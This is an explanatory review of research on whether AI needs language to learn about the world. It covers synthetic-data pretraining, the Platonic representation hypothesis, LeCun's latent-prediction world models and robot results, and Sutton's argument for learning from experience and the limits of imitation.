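Experiments in the opposite direction are more relevant to whether language is special, because the first stage of training contains no words. Hu and colleagues trained transformers on strings of brackets before training them on English. In their most useful bracket language, every opening bracket must eventually close, but pairs may cross, as in ([{])}. Some sentences have a similar structure, with words that depend on others several places back. A model with a billion weights trained first on this language needed 33% fewer tokens in total to reach the same loss on English as one trained only on English.

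The effect depended on what the strings contained. Training first on random strings left the model worse at English than skipping the first stage, and training on strings that repeated themselves, such as 123123, did not help. Too much training on brackets also did harm. Hu and colleagues found that the attention heads the model developed for brackets remained important for its performance on English grammar. Attention heads are the parts of the model that use information from earlier tokens.

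*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses data that come closer to testing inference. A neural cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which a small neural network sets each cell's next value from the cells around it. The grids are 12 by 12, with ten possible cell values. The small network gets new random weights for each sequence of grids, so each sequence follows its own hidden rule, and a model has to infer that rule from the first few grids to predict the rest.

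After 164 million tokens of this, the models trained as usual on web text, mathematics or code. Their final perplexity was 4–6% lower than that of models without the first stage, and they reached those models' final perplexity with 1.3 to 1.6 times fewer tokens, including the automata tokens. The automata also made a better first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Problem-solving improved less, with the share of school mathematics problems solved within 32 attempts rising from 36.6% to 37.9%.

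Lee and colleagues offer an explanation in which a network's limits are an advantage. They cite an argument by Finzi and colleagues that an observer with limited computing power cannot follow every cell of a large automaton, so it has to learn coarser regularities, such as shapes that travel across the grid and what happens when they collide. A predictor of the everyday world would have to do something similar, because it cannot follow every atom.

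*Procedural Pretraining* gives comparable savings for data from simple algorithms, even though such data made up only 0.1–0.3% of training.

| Source | Data before text | Largest model | Fewest tokens needed for the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Brackets | 1 billion weights | 67% |
| Lee and colleagues | Cellular automata | 3 billion | about 63% |
| *Procedural Pretraining* | Output of simple algorithms | 1.3 billion | 55% for text, 67% for code, 86% for mathematics |

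Much of this saving may come from comparison with models that had poorly scaled starting values. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the automata experiments and found a similar gain, 5.4% in perplexity. They then changed the scale of the token codes' random starting values. That alone improved the text-only model by 9.0%, and the automata no longer gave an advantage.

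Stern and colleagues then compared methods at equal total computation, spending 1–10% of it on brackets, automata or a synthetic language of declarations and references, and the rest on text. This did not predict text better than spending everything on text in any setting, even when the model had only 100 million tokens of text and had to train on them repeatedly. Synthetic data did help when it was added to training on only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, without reducing the text training, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. Their largest model had 881 million weights, so Lee and colleagues' result at three billion has not been tested in this way.

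Others have also found the effect uneven. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) confirms gains from bracket languages for small English models but finds mixed results for other languages and set-ups. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) reports a benefit that does not show up in perplexity. Small models that spent 1% of their training on a task about stacks, lists where items are added and removed at the same end, scored up to 3.9 points higher on questions that require using several facts in sequence. A task about queues, where items leave in the order they arrived, did not have the same effect. The stack task also worked much better as a separate first stage than mixed in with text. Stern and colleagues, by contrast, found that models forget such a first stage, and they suggest that mixing is more promising.

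Perplexity on text is a harsh test of this idea, since predicting text requires facts, such as the capital of France, that a model can't learn from automata. Even so, the experiments support the limited conclusion that networks can learn to track dependencies and infer hidden rules from data without words, and that some of this ability carries over to language. Nobody has yet shown that more of such data could replace text. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to pretrain entirely on synthetic data and use a small, selected body of text only afterwards, but they too found that, with ten or more cell values, the benefit levelled off or shrank as they added more automata.

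### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If the process behind the data is what matters, networks trained on photographs and networks trained on text should come to represent the world in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that this is happening as models grow. Phillip Isola, who co-wrote the paper, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences in 2025 that language, images and sound are different shadows on the wall, from which one can infer the reality behind them. Levine also uses Plato's cave, but to argue that language models see only the shadow of human thinking. Isola thinks a model can infer the underlying reality from any kind of data, given enough of it.

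Huh and colleagues derive the convergence for an idealised world made up of separate events. Let P(a, b) be the probability that events a and b occur close together in time. They consider networks that learn to tell such pairs from pairs picked at random. If f(a) is the list of numbers with which such a network represents a, the best possible representation satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + constant

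The left side measures how similar the two representations are, and the right side is large when a and b occur together more often than they would by chance. If every event has exactly one image and one description, the images occur together just as often as the descriptions do. A vision network and a language network should then learn the same similarities. For example, Huh and colleagues computed a map of colours from how often the colours appear together in images, and it roughly matches the map that language models learn from text.

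The assumption that each event has one image and one description is strong. Huh and colleagues themselves ask whether language can describe what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and how an image could convey a belief in free speech. Their proof also concerns networks that compare pairs. None of the vision models they tested against language models was trained to predict the next frame of a video, so the evidence of convergence is not direct evidence about next-frame prediction.

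To measure the similarity, they used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represents most similarly. They then found the ten captions that a language model represents as most similar to that image's caption, and counted how many of the ten pairs were the same:

score = (number of neighbours in common) / 10

The alignment between two models is the average of this score over all the images. If two of a lighthouse's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, the lighthouse scores 0.2. Chance would give about 0.01. Better language models aligned more closely with vision models, and the highest score was 0.16. That is about 16 times chance, but on average more than eight in ten neighbours still differ between the two models. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this gap is noise or a real difference.

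### What later measurements found

Some of the apparent convergence came from how it was measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score higher even when their representations are unrelated. Some measures rise with the number of values in each representation. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score by luck. When Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs, recalculated the scores, and counted only what exceeded the shuffled results, the trend towards a shared overall structure largely disappeared. The representations still matched to some extent in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

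Even the agreement about neighbours depends on the size of the set. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set to 15 million, and the agreement score between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a set that large, a car's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision model, but a caption about the same make for the language model. Scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models remained much higher in large sets, between 0.35 and 0.62. When they compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the agreement between vision and language stayed stable. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

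On the other side, *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models agree on fine distinctions that match human judgements, even when an image has several captions. Koepke and colleagues had reported that alignment stops rising with the ability of recent language models. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that detailed captions written by people restore part of the original trend. With these captions, alignment still rises with ability and scores exceed 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models trained on the same kind of data. However, they used sets of 1,024 pairs, so their scores too may mostly reflect agreement about broad categories.

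More scale may not close the remaining gap between vision and language representations. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that the mismatch comes from the data and will persist in larger models. They also found that vision-language models fail less often when their two parts are better aligned. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that the Platonic representation hypothesis has had little testing on models that predict the effects of actions, although those models matter most for robots.

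### Similar representations and unequal abilities

Even if vision and language models converged completely, they might not be able to solve the same problems, because a model can represent a chessboard without being able to plan a winning game. Herbst and colleagues found some evidence of this difference. Language models that did better on tests of general knowledge and school science aligned more closely with a vision model, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.73. Scores on school mathematics, which depends more on reasoning, did not correlate significantly with alignment. Huh and colleagues had found a link with mathematics in earlier models, so the result needs replicating, but it suggests that models may share knowledge of what things are like without sharing the ability to reason about them.

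If every kind of data leads to the same representation, that is no reason to prefer video to text either. Koepke and colleagues point out that some people have read the hypothesis as a reason to train on language alone, since one may as well use the most convenient data. The same reasoning would justify training on images alone.

Huh and colleagues argue more cautiously that scale is sufficient for convergence but not necessarily efficient, and that there should be some exchange rate between pixels and words. In principle, a network trained on video could match one trained on text but need a thousand times as much data or computation. Someone building a robot would find it hard to distinguish that from video not working at all.

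To compare abilities directly, researchers would have to train the same network design on text and on another kind of data, with equal computation, and then test how well both models infer the same hidden rules. Breslow and colleagues' experiments with genomes come close to this, and the puzzles that video models have begun to solve are also relevant. The rate of improvement would be as informative as the final score. A model that lags behind but improves just as fast with each doubling of data may only need more data, whereas one that stops improving is probably missing something that text provides.

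## The view that models should predict abstract states instead of words or pixels

Yann LeCun agrees that machines can learn about the world without language. The website of his new company, AMI Labs, declares, "Real intelligence does not start in language. It starts in the world," as quoted in Quartz. LeCun thinks video models lag behind language models because researchers train them to predict every pixel of the future, when they should predict an abstract summary of it, an approach called latent prediction. He won the Turing Award in 2018 for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he left to build latent prediction models and raised a reported $1 billion for AMI Labs.

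### LeCun's case against predicting pixels

LeCun asked in a 2022 position paper how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals (abstract reproduced in Benzon, *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*). His proposal centres on a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action.

He made the same case in a September 2026 keynote, translated in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. He measures intelligence by how quickly someone learns a new task and how many kinds of task they can learn quickly. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, but developers have billions of hours of recordings and still can't build a car that drives itself everywhere. He accepts that AI can write code and win mathematics olympiads.

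LeCun also compares quantities of data. All public text comes to about 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 10^14 bytes, and a person would need 400,000 years to read it. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres, each carrying about one byte a second. The translation gives a four-year-old 60,000 waking hours, which must be a slip, since four years contain only 35,000 hours. At eleven waking hours a day, the total is about 16,000 hours:

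2,000,000 fibres × 1 byte per second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

So a small child has taken in about as many bytes through the eyes as there are in all public text. But if most visual detail is worthless, as LeCun argues, the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much the child could learn.

He calls pixel prediction a false problem. If a camera points at the corner of a room, the next frame depends on whether somebody walks in or the light changes, and the current frame doesn't contain that information. Text is easier to predict because a language model can spread its probability over a finite list of tokens and because, as Levine also argues, the writer has already left out irrelevant details such as the wallpaper.

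If a video model must output a single frame and is trained to minimise squared error, its best output is the average of all the possible frames. A leaf that is equally likely to swing left or right therefore becomes a faint smudge in both places. Modern video generators avoid this by sampling one possible future, but they still have to generate details such as individual leaves.

### Latent prediction, step by step

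Suppose a tiny black-and-white video shows a white ball moving in front of blowing leaves. Each frame has 1,000 pixels. The ball covers eight of them and moves three pixels to the right per frame, while each leaf pixel is randomly black (0) or white (1) in every frame. The best guess for a leaf pixel is 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. A pixel predictor that ignores the ball has a total error of about 250. One that tracks the ball perfectly still has an error of 992 × 0.25 = 248, so learning how the ball moves reduces the error by less than 1%.

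Real leaves are more of a distraction because they are partly predictable. A branch that swings left will swing back. If modelling how branches sway let a network cut its error on the leaves by a tenth, the error would fall by about 25, or twelve times the reduction it gets from the ball.

Latent prediction models compare their predictions with what actually happens using a learned code instead of pixels. Let x be the current frame, y the next frame, and a an action, such as a push.

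1. An encoder E turns the current frame into a short list of numbers, E(x).
2. A predictor P receives E(x) and the action, and outputs a guess at the code of the next frame.
3. The encoder turns the real next frame into E(y).
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between the guess and E(y).

If E outputs only the ball's position, E(x) might be 20. Without a push, P outputs 23, which matches E(y), so the loss is zero. After a push that adds two pixels, the right output is 25. If E also included the brightness of one leaf pixel, P's best guess for that brightness would be 0.5, and the loss would rise by 0.25 on average. Training therefore favours an encoder that ignores the leaves.

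Unfortunately, the loss is even lower when the encoder discards everything. If the encoder E outputs 0 for every frame, the predictor P can always output 0, and the loss is zero although the network has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Word and pixel predictors can't collapse like this because their targets come directly from the data.

One remedy is to require each number in the code to have an average of zero and a variance of one over the training data, and to be uncorrelated with the others. A constant has no variance, so it no longer qualifies. In the simplest case there is no action, and the predictor just passes the code on unchanged. If a number has correlation ρ between one frame and the next, it adds

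1 + 1 − 2ρ = 2(1 − ρ)

to the loss. The ball's position, with a correlation of perhaps 0.99, costs 0.02, while a random leaf pixel costs 2. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove the general version, in which an encoder with room for k numbers keeps the k most predictable features. (JEPA, for joint-embedding predictive architecture, is LeCun's name for this design.)

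The same formula shows that predictability is an imperfect guide to what matters. The colour of a wall differs between clips but never changes within one, so its correlation is 1 and it incurs no penalty. An encoder with room for only one number would keep the wall's colour and discard the ball. Some unpredictable things also matter a great deal, such as whether a pedestrian will step into the road. Motion is another difficulty, because a single frame shows where a ball is but not how fast it is moving. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) reports a "velocity blind spot" in latent world models, confirms it on officially released ones, and corrects it by separating pose from motion.

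### V-JEPA 2 and planning towards a photograph

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta, including LeCun, tested latent prediction on a large scale (2025). They trained an encoder with a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid patches of each clip and trained the network to predict the codes of the hidden patches from the visible ones.

To prevent collapse, they took the target codes from a second encoder, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first one's. Training doesn't adjust the second encoder directly, so the network can't simply pull the targets towards a constant. A constant code would still score perfectly, but training is much less likely to produce one.

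People chose what to film and what to include in this video. It included 134,000 hours of tutorials, and Assran and colleagues filtered a larger YouTube collection for scenes that resembled existing datasets, mostly of human activities. In a smaller test, filtering raised average accuracy on recognition tasks by 1.4 points. The results therefore don't show what a model would learn from video recorded by fixed cameras.

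Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder, which also rules out collapse, and trained a new predictor with 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of robot video. The video shows people steering a robot arm by remote control, including failures, and the team used no labels for the task or for success. The predictor takes the code of the current frame, the arm's position and a movement command, and outputs the code of the next frame.

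The robot plans by searching for a movement that should bring it closer to a goal. Someone supplies a photograph of the desired result, and the encoder turns it into a code. The computer draws 800 random movements, predicts the code that would follow each one, and measures how far each predicted code is from the goal code. It draws new movements around the best ones and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot then makes the chosen movement, takes a new picture and starts again. LeCun's (2023) slides for a talk at MIT describe reasoning and planning as energy minimisation. For this robot, the energy is the distance between the predicted code and the goal code.

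Assran and colleagues tried this in two labs that don't appear in the robot recordings. In both labs, they compared it with Octo, a model they trained to imitate recorded movements. In the second lab only, they also compared it with Cosmos, a video generator they adapted to predict the effects of the robot's movements.

| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2, second lab |
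|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

Each figure rests on only ten trials per lab. The labs were new, but picking things up and putting them down is common in the robot recordings, so the figures don't measure success on an unseen task. People also did some of the planning for picking and placing by giving the robot two intermediate photographs as well as the final one, and the program switched between them after a fixed number of steps. They also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

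Latent prediction was faster in the comparison with Cosmos. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per movement and Cosmos took four minutes, even though Cosmos evaluated only 80 candidates per round, a tenth as many as V-JEPA 2. Because Cosmos had fewer candidates to choose from, it is harder to say how much of the difference in success comes from better predictions. On the other hand, Cosmos had seven billion weights and had trained on 20 million hours of video.

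Another test, without a robot, used recordings of people cooking. A small classifier used V-JEPA 2's codes to predict which action would begin a second later. The right action was among its top five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system, which used a language model with eight billion weights. This is good evidence that a network can learn to anticipate people's actions a second ahead without training on text.

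### The successors of 2026

A newer encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, preserves more of the spatial layout of a scene, according to *JEPA-WAM* (2026). Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, froze it and trained predictors with between 22 million and eight billion weights on top. They used 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error fell so regularly with computation that a curve fitted to models of up to two billion weights closely predicted the errors of the larger ones:

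L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

L is the error on unseen scenes, C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited computation. The other letters are fitted constants. Language models have similar scaling laws, but the error of the largest models in these tests is already close to E, so more computation alone would reduce it only slightly.

In a simulated kitchen, harder skills took more computation to learn. Models learned to move a robot arm to a position after about 10^20 operations, and to do so while holding an object after 3 × 10^20. Getting around an obstacle took about 10^21, and no model could push an object towards a target with less than about 10^22.

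Zholus and colleagues also tested the models on a real robot arm, giving each model only a photograph of the final state. For reference, they ran two vision-language-action models (robot models built on a pretrained model of images and text), π0-FAST and π0.5, which received written instructions.

| Model | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |
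| RoboJEPA, 4 billion weights | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | 67% | 50% | 27% |

Zholus and colleagues warn that the two kinds of model are not directly comparable because they differ in training and in how they receive the goal. They suggest that π0.5 failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in the robot data. Giving the goal as a photograph avoids that problem, but the photograph also shows exactly where the arm and the object should end up. RoboJEPA scored 27% at picking and placing without intermediate photographs, which suggests that those photographs contributed a lot to V-JEPA 2's results, although the set-ups differ in other ways too.

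*LeWorldModel* (2026) trains the encoder and predictor together from pixels instead of freezing the encoder first. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) lists it among recent designs whose codes are stable and do not collapse.

LeCun's company has extended the criticism from pixels to words. Balestriero and LeCun show that next-token prediction is a kind of latent prediction, in which x is the start of a document and y is its continuation. Because both come from one document, they share the author's style and choice of words, and the network uses part of its representation to encode these. A text encoder with 109 million weights was instead trained on pairs of separate descriptions of a scene, which share only the scene. It agreed with an image encoder on 18.4% of nearest neighbours, compared with 15.4% for a language model with 72 billion weights. On the same texts, next-token prediction needed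 42 times as many training samples to reach a given level of agreement.

This is the neighbour score that Huh and colleagues used, again with 1,024 pairs, so it may mostly reflect broad categories. It also doesn't measure reasoning. The small encoder may organise scenes more like an image model does, but that doesn't mean it could write a program or infer a hidden rule.

### Evidence from monkeys

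If animals predict abstract states, their neural activity should resemble that of networks that do the same. *Neural Foundations of Mental Simulation* (Nayebi, Rajalingham and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) compared networks with recordings from the frontal cortex of two monkeys playing a version of Pong in which the ball passes behind a screen before it reaches the paddle. The networks had trained on other videos, mainly of simulated objects that fall, roll and collide. The researchers measured how well each network's internal state predicted the activity of 1,889 recorded units while the ball was out of sight.

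| What the network predicts | Match with the neurons |
|---|---|
| Codes from the two best video encoders | 46–49% |
| Nothing (the same two encoders alone) | 19–25% |
| Codes from encoders trained on still images | 30% at most |
| Pixels | 14–25% |
| Codes for separate objects | 14–23% |

For comparison, the true position of the hidden ball gives a match of 51%. Pixel predictors did better in the simulated world they had trained on, where they came closest to human judgements about whether two objects would touch. But in Pong, one predicted that the ball would stay still.

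The result supports predicting in an abstract code, but the choice of code mattered, since a third video encoder matched the neurons poorly (7–18%). The result gives less support to LeCun's method for learning the code, because one of the two best encoders, VC-1, learned by reconstructing hidden parts of single frames, and the other, R3M, learned partly from language. The pixel predictors were small by current standards, so a modern video generator might match the neurons better.

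### Do errors multiply?

LeCun has a separate argument against language models, which he popularised in talks in 2023. Suppose each token has a probability e of making the answer irreversibly wrong. The probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then (1 − e)^n. If e is 1%, a 100-token answer stays correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer only 0.004% of the time.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every token and impossible to correct. Real errors cluster at a few difficult steps, while most tokens either are easy or have several acceptable alternatives. The assumption about correction matters most. Suppose that a model that has gone wrong has a probability r of recovering at each later token. In a long answer, the probability of being on course settles at

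r / (e + r)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, that is about 95%, and it is practically the same after 1,000 tokens as after 100.

Current models that reason at length before answering often recover from a mistake by noticing it and redoing the step. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge made with Claude runs to 17 million lines. If each line had independently had a one-in-a-million chance of an error that nobody could fix, the chance of a correct proof would have been about one in 24 million. Lean rejects invalid steps, so Alpöge and Claude could find the errors and correct them. The argument still applies to long tasks with no checker, where a model may not notice that it has gone wrong and r may be close to zero.

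In his 2026 keynote, LeCun says that no reasoning happens inside the network as it produces a single token. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that Claude selects a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. LeCun also says that, to make up for this lack of reasoning, models write far more tokens than the answer needs. This fairly describes how reasoning models work, but it doesn't explain why a method that gets to the right answer shouldn't count as reasoning.

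Latent predictors also accumulate errors when they use their own outputs as inputs, as robots that imitate recordings do. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that their model's predictions get worse the further ahead it predicts. Zholus and colleagues reduced the problem by training the predictor on ten steps of its own output instead of two. Performance on the obstacle task improved reliably with more computation only after this change. A robot can also reduce the problem by looking at the scene again after every movement and replacing its prediction with a real observation.

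### The reply from video generators

Many developers now build robot models on video generators, which suggests that predicting visual detail is not a dead end. These robot models, called world action models, predict future video and movements together. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes four designs. In the first, the model generates a picture of the future, and a second network works out the movements that lead to it. The second uses the generator's internal features without producing a finished video. The third generates video and movements jointly, as in DreamZero, which *PAN 2* (2026) credits with using video prediction to learn transferable skills. The fourth predicts the future only during training, to help the model learn the movements.

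Most of these video generators predict compressed codes rather than raw pixels, but the codes must contain enough detail to redraw the frame, so the model still has to predict things like leaves. LeCun may be right that this wastes capacity, but a large enough network can evidently learn how objects move anyway.

The heavy computation that pixel prediction requires is easier to demonstrate. *ZimaBlue* (2026) points out that generating high-quality video takes a lot of computation and can reduce how often a robot updates its movements. Using the generators' internal features instead of finished video takes less computation and brings them closer to LeCun's design. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) goes further and builds a world action model on latent-prediction features.

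*From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites a study finding that prediction, rather than reconstruction, makes video models' internal representations useful for actions. The review treats this as support for predicting abstract states. But video generators learn to predict too, so the finding also helps explain why they work.

A practical drawback of latent prediction is that people can't see what the model predicts by looking at a code. Zholus and colleagues had to train a separate video generator to turn RoboJEPA's codes into pictures. That generator also fills in the three frames between each pair of codes, so the pictures only partly reflect RoboJEPA's predictions.

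## The view that inference has to be learned by acting

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks that intelligence comes from trying things and observing the results. He therefore considers recordings the wrong place to start, whether a model predicts their words, their pixels or an abstract representation of them. If he is right, a model that only predicts what others did will lack something that more text or video can't supply.

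### Sutton's case against imitation

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton argues that a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, whereas a model of the world would have to predict what will happen. He also argues that the language model has no goal, because predicting a token changes nothing outside the model, and that without a goal there is no right thing to say. He concludes that pretraining can't even provide useful prior knowledge, since prior knowledge is a first guess at some truth, and he sees no truth in the training to check the guess against.

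Patel objects that next-token prediction is a guess about what comes next, followed by a correction. Sutton replies that the next token is something the model should say, not the world's response to what the model did. His reply is too strong as a description of text. If a lab report reads "we heated the solution and it turned", the next word is a colour that the chemist didn't choose, so predicting the word means predicting what happened. But the chemist, not the model, heated the solution, and the model can't try a higher temperature.

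Sutton also denies that language models are surprised in any meaningful sense, because an unexpected reply from a user doesn't change them. In ordinary use it doesn't change a model's weights, but as Patel points out, in-context learning does change what the model predicts next, though only until the conversation ends. When Patel brings up the models' gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton answers that mathematics is different, because a system can have the goal of finding a proof and can compute what follows from its assumptions. In the physical world, he argues, the consequences of actions have to be learned by observing them. The machine-checked proofs of 2026 are therefore weaker evidence against his view than they might seem.

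Patel's best question is why developers shouldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton sees no reason in principle why that must fail. He argues from the history of AI, in which methods built on human knowledge have repeatedly lost to methods that rely on experience and computation. He suggests that researchers get locked into the human-knowledge approach, but admits this explanation is speculation.

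They also disagree about how children learn. Sutton says that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them the right muscle movements. Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to copy the last. Sutton accepts this but considers such copying a small addition to trial and error, and thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

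Benjamin Spiegel, in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), reaches a similar position by considering physical tasks. People can play the board game Othello with pen and paper, but they can't sweep a floor that way. He conjectures that language models handle the physical world by learning very elaborate rules about words. The sentence "The fridge is in the apple" is grammatical, but people reject it because they know how big fridges are. A model could reject it with a special rule for "fridge" and "apple", and an enormous amount of text could supply a rule for every such pair. The example shows only that such rules are possible.

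Spiegel's other argument concerns the concepts that appear in text, which people spent hundreds of thousands of years forming and refining. Levine thinks language models succeed because they receive these concepts ready-made. Spiegel thinks this is why they fall short, since a model that receives finished concepts gets little practice in forming new ones. He would rather begin with systems that perceive and act, and let the differences between handling text and handling images develop from there.

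### Learning from consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose a research programme based on these objections. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the DeepMind programs that mastered Go and chess. He and Sutton want agents that keep learning for months or years, act through computers and instruments as well as conversation, and receive rewards that depend on what their actions cause. Today, people often score a model's answer just by reading it. An expert reading a cake recipe can only judge whether it looks good, so training on such scores won't lead a model to recipes that experts underrate. Someone who has eaten the cake can report how it tasted, and Silver and Sutton call this kind of feedback a grounded reward.

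"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses the history of physics to argue that imitating human reasoning limits what a model can learn. A model trained on the best human reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses and running experiments. An agent that doesn't test its ideas against the world becomes, in the paper's words, "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

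Silver and Sutton's main recent example is AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. This supports their claim that experience can take a system beyond its human examples, but AlphaProof did start from such examples. Silver and Sutton also concede that earlier reinforcement learning was confined to closed problems with precisely defined rewards, and that human text gave AI its breadth. They are therefore more open in the paper to combining human data and experience than Sutton is in the interview.

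Silver has since left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, with a reported first funding round of about a billion dollars, according to *Era of Experience* (2026). Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. He now estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

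### Watching a choice and making one

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) makes the difference between imitation and experience mathematically precise. It shows that a perfect predictor of an expert's behaviour can go wrong as soon as it has to act in the expert's place.

In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In them,

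p(prize left | opened left) = 1

This is the right probability for someone watching the expert. If the expert reaches for the left box, a viewer can safely predict a prize.

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, and the expert opened each box half the time, so it picks one at random. Suppose it picks the left. If it treats its own move like a move in the recordings, Bayes' rule gives

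p(prize left | opened left) = p(opened left | prize left) · p(prize left) / p(opened left) = 1 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

The model then assigns a probability of 1 to finding a prize, and it would have done the same after picking the right-hand box, although the true probability is 0.5. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The error lies in the term p(opened left | prize left), which describes how an informed expert chooses. The model chose without that information, so its choice is no evidence about the boxes. Researchers on causality write do(a) for an action that someone sets from outside, and call it an intervention. Opening a box at random leaves the probability of each arrangement at 0.5, so

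p(prize | do(open left)) = p(prize | open left, prize left) · p(prize left) + p(prize | open left, prize right) · p(prize right) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

More recordings wouldn't help, because the model already has the probabilities in the recordings exactly right.

The error is more damaging when choices repeat. Ortega and colleagues simulated a row of five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best, plays it 60% of the time and plays each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model imitating the expert tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%, but if the model counts its own choice as evidence, the probability rises to 33%. Choosing machine 3 multiplies the odds in its favour over any other machine by six (0.6/0.1), and losing divides them by three (0.75/0.25),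 so each time the model plays the machine and loses, the odds double. The model that treated its own moves as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of three simulated runs of 20 rounds, while a model that treated them as interventions found the best machine in all three of its runs.

Something similar can happen with words. Someone who writes "The bridge opened in 1931" has usually looked up the year. A model that hasn't learned the year may still output one, and it then predicts the rest of the text as if a well-informed writer had supplied the date. It might go on to name the mayor who cut the ribbon that year. This is a plausible reason language models state false things confidently, though not the only one. Ortega and colleagues add that if developers put a model's output back into its training text, further training will reinforce the mistakes.

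The problem disappears if the model can see whatever the expert used to choose. If the boxes were made of glass, for example, imitation would work perfectly. Similarly, a robot is less prone to self-delusion when its cameras show everything that guided the person in the recordings. But a person might open the left-hand drawer because they put the scissors there that morning, when no camera was recording. Narration could supply the missing reason, which is a stronger argument for training on people explaining their actions than the general idea that language is informative.

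A model can also learn correctly from recordings of random choices. If the person in the recordings tossed a coin to choose a box, the prize would turn up half the time, and a model would learn the true chance. Medical researchers assign treatments at random for the same reason, and a reader of their results can learn what a drug does without giving it to anyone. The argument therefore proves that recordings of well-informed people are insufficient when their reasons are hidden, as they are in most videos of skilled work, but not that every learner has to act for itself.

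Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model choose during training and then showing it what the expert would have done in the same situation. The expert has to be present, because if the model opens the right-hand box where a recorded expert opened the left, the rest of the recording no longer applies. They left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

### How small errors grow

An imitator can also fail even when no information is hidden from it. Suppose a model learns to steer from recordings of a driver who never leaves the middle of the lane. At some point the model steers slightly wrong and the car drifts towards the verge. The recordings contain no views from the verge, so the model is more likely to make another error there, which takes the car even further from the situations in the recordings.

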